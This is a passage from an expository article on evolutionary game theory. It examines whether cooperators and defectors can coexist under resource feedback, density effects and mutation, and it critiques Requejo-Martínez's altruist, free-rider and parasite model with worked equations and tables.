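Both are positive whenever the types coexist, which is the condition for a snowdrift game. In the example they are 300p and 120p. Under the fixed payoffs R = 0, S = 300, T = 120 and P = 0, the population would pass through the same mixtures to the same end point, and only the timing could differ. The 2013 version leads to the same conclusion without the straight-line assumption. Requejo and Camacho found that above the threshold, a population of either type alone is unstable, so each type can invade the other.

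The claim is also weak because the two types don't fully share a niche. Both live on the food that the environment supplies, but defectors can also take food from cooperators' stores. Similarly, a fox that also ate grass would not be a complete competitor of the rabbits it hunts. Ecologists call a predator that competes with its own prey an intraguild predator. Requejo-Martínez largely concedes this point by calling the defectors parasites. Each type also has the kind of advantage that Nicholson thought necessary for coexistence. Cooperators keep the food that defectors use up in attacks, while defectors can take what cooperators have saved.

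Defectors persist in the model because they have a second source of food, the cooperators' stores, much as yeast that cannot split sucrose persists on free glucose. A supporter of the exception could answer that stolen food is the same food and does not count as another resource. But if defectors could not reach those stores, they would use up resources on attacks that brought in nothing from outside their own group, and they would die out. The model also does not contradict the theorem that consumers cannot outnumber resources, because the theorem assumes that species affect one another only by using up a common supply, and defectors also harm cooperators directly by emptying their stores.

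The result is therefore an exception to the everyday version of the principle, in which sharing a food supply is enough for exclusion, but not to Hardin's version, because the two types are not complete competitors and neither multiplies faster at every mixture. The result mainly concerns a rule in game theory that direct, additive interactions cannot produce a snowdrift game. Requejo-Martínez's proof of that rule requires the effects of each act to be fixed. In the model, the rules for stealing are fixed but the amount stolen varies. A biologist who measured the payoffs among well-fed individuals would find a prisoner's dilemma and wrongly predict that the cooperators would die out.

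### Other games with feedback

Population density can change a game even if nobody steals. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, studied public goods games where individuals need empty space nearby to reproduce and sparser populations form smaller groups. In an online tutorial of the same name, Hauert (2006) explains that defectors reduce everyone's payoffs, so the population thins out and the groups shrink until individuals can get back more from their own contributions than they put in, as in the earlier group of two. Cooperators then increase, the population grows, and larger groups favour defectors again.

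The outcome depends on how much the group multiplies its members' contributions. In the examples with groups of up to eight, the whole population died out when the multiplier was 2.3. When it was 5, cooperators and defectors coexisted unless the population started out very sparse or with too many defectors. With multipliers in a narrow range near 2.76, the numbers of both types rose and fell in a lasting cycle. Hauert and his colleagues missed these cycles in their original analysis and described them in a correction later that year.

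Letting the population size vary does not by itself allow cooperators to persist in a prisoner's dilemma. *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations* (Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, 2015) lets payoffs determine who survives when two individuals compete, so the game also sets the population size. If both types have the same birth rate and the same background death rate, a prisoner's dilemma still leaves only one type, and a snowdrift game still produces a mixture. Crowding changes the death rates of both types but not which type has the advantage in a given mixture.

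However, it can greatly change the proportions of cooperators and defectors. In one of Huang and colleagues' snowdrift games, the payoffs are R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0.05. The ordinary replicator equation predicts 47 percent cooperators, but they calculated an equilibrium of about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, or 98 percent cooperators. In their model, the risk of dying in a contest is inversely proportional to the payoff, so a contest between two defectors is twenty times as deadly as one between two cooperators. Because there are so few of them, the defectors will probably die out by chance before the cooperators do, and the population then returns to pure cooperation.

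Some recent models make the payoffs themselves depend on the share of cooperators. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, suppose that defectors ruin the environment. When no cooperators are left, the payoffs are completely reversed, so that a cooperator earns what a defector would earn in a healthy environment, and the other way round. Between the two extremes the payoffs are a weighted average, which multiplies the usual payoff gap by 2x − 1:

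dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[g_C(1 − x) − g_D x].

In a prisoner's dilemma, the term in square brackets is always negative, so cooperators increase when they are below one half of the population and decline when they are above it. The population therefore settles at one half cooperators, whatever the payoffs. This follows from assuming that the environment's effect reverses at the halfway point, so it is hard to treat it as a prediction about any real population. In a snowdrift game, the same feedback harms cooperators by removing their advantage when they are rare, which makes a population of defectors stable.

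Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, allow the payoffs to move between any two games as cooperators become more common. For example, let g_C = 0.25 and g_D = −1 when there are almost no cooperators, which is a harmony game, and g_C = −1 and g_D = 1 when almost everyone cooperates, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the values in between are averages weighted by x, the payoff gap is

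π_C − π_D = (1 − 3x)(1 + x)/4.

This is positive when cooperators are below one third and negative when they are above it, so one third is a stable mixture. But at that mixture g_C is −1/6 and g_D is −1/3, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the payoffs stayed fixed at their values there, one third would become an unstable threshold, which is why Quetti and colleagues call such cases "chimera games".

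Requejo and Camacho's equation has the same form. Their game is a harmony game when cooperators are rare, because defectors then use more resources to steal than they gain, and a prisoner's dilemma when cooperators are common. The mixture lies where one game turns into the other, so the payoffs there are neutral. In both models, an observer who measured the game only at equilibrium would misjudge the mixture's stability. The better test is to make each type rare in turn and see whether it increases under the payoffs that apply then.

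This test assumes that payoffs depend on the current share of cooperators. Quetti and colleagues also consider payoffs that depend on the share some time earlier. In one example, the mixture remains stable for delays of up to about 4.2 time units. With longer delays, cooperators keep increasing because their payoffs still reflect the time when they were scarce. They overshoot and then decline for too long, so their share never settles.

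## Mutation among altruists, free-riders and parasites

In nearly every model so far, offspring have belonged to their parent's type, so a type that died out could not return. If a few of the defectors' offspring are cooperators, cooperation can never vanish completely. Requejo-Martínez included this kind of mutation in a model of altruists, free-riders and parasites. Parasites drive out the other two types unless offspring can mutate from one type to another, in which case all three persist. He argues that the altruists and free-riders do better than mutation alone can explain, but he does not count the result as an exception to the competitive exclusion principle.

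### A steady supply of losers

Suppose that cooperators turn into defectors at a rate μ and defectors turn into cooperators at the same rate. Cooperators then lose μx and gain μ(1 − x), which adds one term to the two-type equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g_C(1 − x) − g_D x] + μ(1 − 2x).

The new term pushes the population towards an even split. In a prisoner's dilemma where defectors always lead by the same amount s, selection pushes towards zero cooperators, and the two forces balance at

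x = [s + 2μ − √(s² + 4μ²)]/(2s).

With s = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, cooperators settle at 0.99 percent of the population. When μ is much smaller than s, the formula is close to μ/s, which here is 1 percent. Mutation adds cooperators at a rate of 0.001 per time unit. Each new line of cooperators shrinks by about a tenth per time unit, so it lasts about ten units on average, and 0.001 × 10 is 1 percent. Biologists call this a mutation–selection balance, and it also explains why slightly harmful gene variants persist in a population.

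In a symmetric stag hunt, where g_C and g_D are both −s, the equation factors into

dx/dt = (2x − 1)[s x(1 − x) − μ].

An even mixture is always a rest point. Two others exist where x(1 − x) = μ/s, which requires μ < s/4 because x(1 − x) is at most 1/4. In that range the even mixture is unstable, and the population settles at one of the other two points, with one type common and the other rare. As μ rises, these points move towards the middle and merge there at μ = s/4. When μ is s/4 or higher, every population ends up evenly split.

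The next table gives the stable shares of cooperators for s = 0.1. In its snowdrift game, g_C and g_D are both +0.1.

| Mutation rate μ | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.0% or 99.0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.0% | 11.3% or 88.7% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 27.6% or 72.4% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 21.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 38.2% | 50% | 50% |

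Mutation also limits Hardin's claim that no difference in growth rates is too small to matter. Suppose that a clerk's errors in his savings bank move one dollar in a million from each account to the other every year. The depositor earning 2 percent interest then permanently keeps about 1 percent of the money. If the errors move one dollar in ten thousand, which is about the size of the gap between the two interest rates, that depositor keeps 38 percent.

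### Mutation at birth

The term μ(1 − 2x) makes individuals switch type at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone reproduces. That suits people who sometimes try another behaviour at random. Genetic mutations mostly arise when genes are copied, so a type that has more offspring also produces more mutants. The replicator–mutator equation describes this case:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji − x_i f̄.

Here f_j is the fitness of type j, read as its number of offspring, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and q_ji is the probability that the offspring of a type j parent belongs to type i. In *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), for example, an offspring takes up each of the types other than its parent's with the same small probability. For cooperators and defectors who produce the wrong type with probability q, the equation becomes

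dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) + q[(1 − x)f_D − x f_C].

If everyone's fitness is close to 1, the last term is close to q(1 − 2x), and the two kinds of mutation are nearly the same. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) derives such a limit, in which selection and mutation are both weak and adding a constant to everyone's fitness has no effect.

Outside that limit, the constant matters. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) put both kinds of mutation into one equation and solved it for public goods games. In groups of five where each cooperator contributes 1 and the group triples the contributions, a cooperator always earns 0.4 less than a defector. If individuals switch type at a rate of 0.01, cooperators settle at 2.4 percent. If mutants arise only at birth, with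 a probability of 1 percent, cooperators die out. Defectors on their own earn nothing, so in this equation they have no offspring, mutant or otherwise. Cooperators persist only if the probability of mutation at birth, q, is above 1/7, and even then they remain a minority.

This extinction is an artefact of treating a payoff of zero as zero births. If everyone has a baseline fitness of 1 in addition to the payoffs, mutation at birth with q = 0.01 keeps cooperators at 2.6 percent, close to the result for switching at a fixed rate.

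### Altruists, free-riders and parasites

In Requejo-Martínez's model, an altruist gives its partner a benefit b_a at a cost c_a to itself. A free-rider does nothing. A parasite takes b_p from its partner at a cost c_p to itself. In his main example both benefits are 2 and both costs are 1, which gives the following payoffs.

| | meeting an altruist | meeting a free-rider | meeting a parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
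| payoff to an altruist | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| payoff to a free-rider | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| payoff to a parasite | 3 | 1 | −1 |

In every column, a free-rider earns 1 more than an altruist, and a parasite earns 1 more than a free-rider. In general, these gaps are c_a and b_p − c_p, and they do not depend on the partner or the mixture, because the effects of each act are fixed and add up. Any two of the three types therefore play a prisoner's dilemma with equal gains from switching. The free-rider is the defector against an altruist and the cooperator against a parasite.

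Without mutation, the ratio of altruists to free-riders and the ratio of free-riders to parasites both shrink exponentially. If each type starts as a third of the population, parasites exceed 99 percent after 4.6 time units. The average payoff falls from 0 toward −1. It would be 0 in a population of only free-riders and 1 in a population of only altruists, so selection leads to the single-type population with the lowest average payoff.

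Requejo-Martínez added mutation using the replicator–mutator equation. He set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff. Since a number of offspring cannot be negative, he chose the largest weight w that keeps every fitness at zero or above, which is 1/4 in this example. All three types persisted at mutation rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45, and the altruists and free-riders became more common as the rate rose.

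He compared these shares with a baseline of μ/n, where n is the number of types. The shares of altruists and free-riders exceeded it, so he concluded that their survival "cannot be explained by the mutation term alone" and that each helps the other withstand the parasites. In a heading, he attributes this to assortment.

However, the baseline of μ/n is too low. A type has that share if its members leave no offspring and only new mutants replace them, so any losing type that still reproduces has a larger share. In the two-type example at the start of this section, cooperators made up 1 percent of the population, although mutation supplied only 0.1 percent per time unit and nothing in the game favoured them. The proper baseline is the share expected under ordinary mutation–selection balance.

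In a population almost entirely of parasites, a parasite has a fitness of 1/2, a free-rider 1/4 and an altruist 0. All altruists are therefore new mutants, and their share should be close to μ/3, where μ is the mutation rate. Free-riders leave half as many offspring as parasites. For every hundred new free-rider mutants, there are about fifty free-riders descended from the previous generation's mutants, twenty-five from those of the generation before, and so on, for a total of two hundred, so their share should be close to 2μ/3. At a mutation rate of 0.05, the predicted shares are 1.7 percent altruists and 3.3 percent free-riders.

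Requejo-Martínez does not specify his mutation probabilities. The table below assumes that a mutant is equally likely to belong to any of the three types, including its parent's, which fits his baseline. If mutants always differed from their parents, each row would describe a mutation rate one third lower. The last two columns show the results when one of the two losing types is removed and the probability of mutating into the other remaining type stays at μ/3.

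| Mutation rate μ | μ/3 | Altruists | Free-riders | Parasites | Altruists with parasites only | Free-riders with parasites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.15 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 11.3% | 82.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.45 | 15.0% | 21.2% | 29.6% | 49.3% | 19.4% | 29.0% |

The simple balance predicts the first row well. The last two columns are evidence against the idea that altruists and free-riders protect each other. Requejo-Martínez's claim that neither type survives when mixed only with parasites is true only without mutation. With the same mutation, each type keeps almost the same share with parasites alone as it does when the other type is also present.

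The small remaining differences come from changes in average fitness, not from assortment. If free-riders replace some of the parasites, everybody is robbed a little less often and has slightly higher fitness. A fixed handicap is then a smaller fraction of an altruist's fitness, so altruists decline a little more slowly. This effect disappears if individuals switch type at a fixed rate. Requejo-Martínez reports similar results for that version. Only the fitness gaps between types then affect the shares, and b_a is not part of any gap, just as the benefit dropped out of the donation game. With fitness gaps of 0.25 and a switching rate of 0.01, the shares are 2.0 percent altruists and 3.8 percent free-riders, compared with the 2 and 4 percent given by dividing the mutation rate by the disadvantage.

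He also found that the three types approach equal thirds when altruists give up little and parasites gain little. The types then have similar payoffs, so selection is weak, and altruists make up about a third of the population because mutation spreads it evenly across the types, not because cooperation succeeds.

### One species or three?

Requejo-Martínez gives a different reason for denying that the model breaks the exclusion principle. He argues that the principle applies to species, and that altruists, free-riders and parasites are behavioural types of one species because they mutate into one another.

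That matches the wording of Hardin's first condition, which concerns populations that do not interbreed, but it fits poorly with the rest of his article, because he also applied the principle to competing variants of one gene. He called this application "direct and undeniable" and wrote that people had acknowledged its consequences, usually implicitly, since at least Haldane's work of 1924. Such variants belong to one species by definition, and they can mutate into one another. Exempting competitors from the principle because they belong to one species would therefore exclude Hardin's own example.

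It would also exclude much of Requejo-Martínez's own use of the principle. When he translates the principle into games, he writes that only one "species or behaviour" survives. His fast and thrifty users of food can be a resident type and its mutant, yet he counts the disappearance of one of them as competitive exclusion.

His conclusion is right, but there is a better argument for it, based on descent. In the two-type example, cooperators stay at 1 percent of the population. Yet the number of people descended from any particular group of cooperators through an unbroken line of cooperators, and still cooperating, shrinks by about 10 percent per time unit. After 70 time units, it is less than a thousandth of the group's original size. The other cooperators come from more recent mutants. Selection excludes every line of cooperators, as the principle predicts, but defectors keep starting new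 ones. Hardin's conclusion that the slower population becomes extinct assumes that the faster one does not keep producing new members of the slower one.

Stopping mutation shows whether selection or constant resupply by mutation maintains coexistence. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperators' 1 percent share would then halve about every seven time units. In the snowdrift game, the population would stay at one half cooperators. The stag hunt with μ = 0.03 also has a stable mixture at one half, but there selection pushes the population away from the middle and mutation keeps it there. If mutation stopped, even the smallest deviation would grow until one type had taken over.

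Mutation also complicates the test in which a type is made rare to see whether it increases, because with mutation any type increases when it is rare enough. If cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma start at 0.1 percent of the population, selection lowers their share by 0.01 percentage points per time unit while mutation raises it by 0.1, so their share grows even though each cooperator leaves fewer descendants than each defector. The increase must come from the rare type's own offspring for the test to show that selection maintains coexistence.

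When mutation sustains a rare type, researchers do not usually call it coexistence. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026) adds a small fixed rate of switching between strategies to a model of defectors and upstream reciprocators, who pass on help after receiving it. The only stable state is a mixture made up almost entirely of defectors. The paper concludes that defectors dominate and that upstream reciprocators cannot robustly emerge without help from a third type, which bases its behaviour on reputation.

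### When mutants change the payoffs

In Requejo-Martínez's model, mutation adds members of the losing types but does not change the differences in fitness between types. In games where those differences depend on the mix of types present, a steady supply of one type can change which of the others selection favours.

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, modelled people choosing strategies in a public goods game. At each step, one individual either picks a strategy at random, with probability μ, or compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and copies the other's strategy if it earns more. The researchers call the random choices exploration. They considered exploration rates above 10 percent reasonable for humans, partly because about 20 percent of players cooperate in compulsory public goods experiments without punishment, even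 though defecting always earns more.

With only cooperators and defectors, defectors were the majority at every exploration rate below 1. This imitation rule is the strongest possible selection, since even a tiny payoff advantage decides every comparison. It is also the source of the baseline of μ/n, which for strategies that nobody copies is the smallest share that exploration allows. In a large population, the rule gives a cooperator share that satisfies

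x = μ/2 + (1 − μ)x².

Exploration alone would keep 20 percent of players cooperating only if about 35 percent of all decisions were random. This is a lot for a game in which one option is always better, so the players in the experiments probably also had other reasons to cooperate.

The result changed when Traulsen and his colleagues added punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. When exploration was rare, defectors still prevailed. Cooperators who do not punish earn as much as punishers once no defectors are left, so they can replace the punishers by chance, and defectors can then invade. At exploration rates around 0.2, there were two stable mixtures, one mostly of defectors and the other mostly of cooperators. At 0.5, the only stable mixture had cooperators as the most common type. Exploration keeps producing punishers, whose fines push the defectors' payoff below that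 of the cooperators. The punishers do poorly because they always have defectors to fine.

Selection favours cooperators over defectors in the final mixture, but only because mutation maintains the punishers. If mutation stopped, the population could return to defection by the route just described. The types therefore still need mutation to coexist, although mutation alone does not explain the cooperators' success. This differs from the simple balance between supply and removal found among altruists, free-riders and parasites.

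Another version of the game includes loners, who don't play and receive a small fixed payoff. Defectors do better than cooperators, loners do better than a population of defectors, and cooperators do better than a population of loners once at least two cooperators can play together. Requejo-Martínez notes that in large populations the three types cycle endlessly without mutation and settle into a stable mixture with it. Selection already maintains coexistence here by bringing back whichever type becomes rare, so mutation only stabilizes it. In a finite population with very rare mutation, Traulsen and colleagues found that one type repeatedly excludes the others. The population is all loners about half the time, all cooperators a quarter of the time and all defectors a quarter of the time, and it changes from one type to another only after a mutant appears.

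More recent work studies repeated games, where strategies can respond to a partner's earlier moves. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated constant defectors, constant cooperators and a generous form of Tit for Tat that forgives one defection in ten. In a population of 100, with a cost of helping equal to 70 percent of the benefit, nearly everyone defected almost all the time when fewer than about 0.4 percent of updates were random. When roughly 2.5 to 6 percent were random, most individuals played the generous strategy and about 90 percent of moves were cooperative.

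Mutation supplied enough generous players at once to carry the population over a threshold, like that of a stag hunt, beyond which reciprocators earn more than defectors. It also maintained a few defectors, which helped cooperation last. Without any defectors, constant cooperators earn exactly as much as generous players and can spread by chance until the population is easy to exploit. A few defectors are enough to make constant cooperators earn less than generous players. When Tkadlec and colleagues left out the constant cooperators, the cooperation rate no longer peaked at intermediate mutation rates, so a model with two types would not have shown this peak.

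Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended this to larger populations and many more strategies. With 1,000 individuals and strong selection, populations playing a costly donation game spent nearly all their time in a cooperative state when the mutation rate was between 0.5 and 5 percent. Above 5 percent, mutation overwhelmed selection and cooperation fell to an intermediate level. Nowak points out that mutation has a different role in the game with punishers, where full cooperation is unstable and mutation has to keep supplying the type that gives cooperators their advantage. In repeated games, cooperation can be stable by itself, and mutation helps the population reach it and keep it.

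These cooperative populations contain many strategies, but they are weak evidence that cooperators and defectors can coexist. Most of the common strategies cooperate with one another and earn nearly the same payoffs, so selection between them is weak. Constant defectors remain rare because selection removes them about as fast as mutation reintroduces them.
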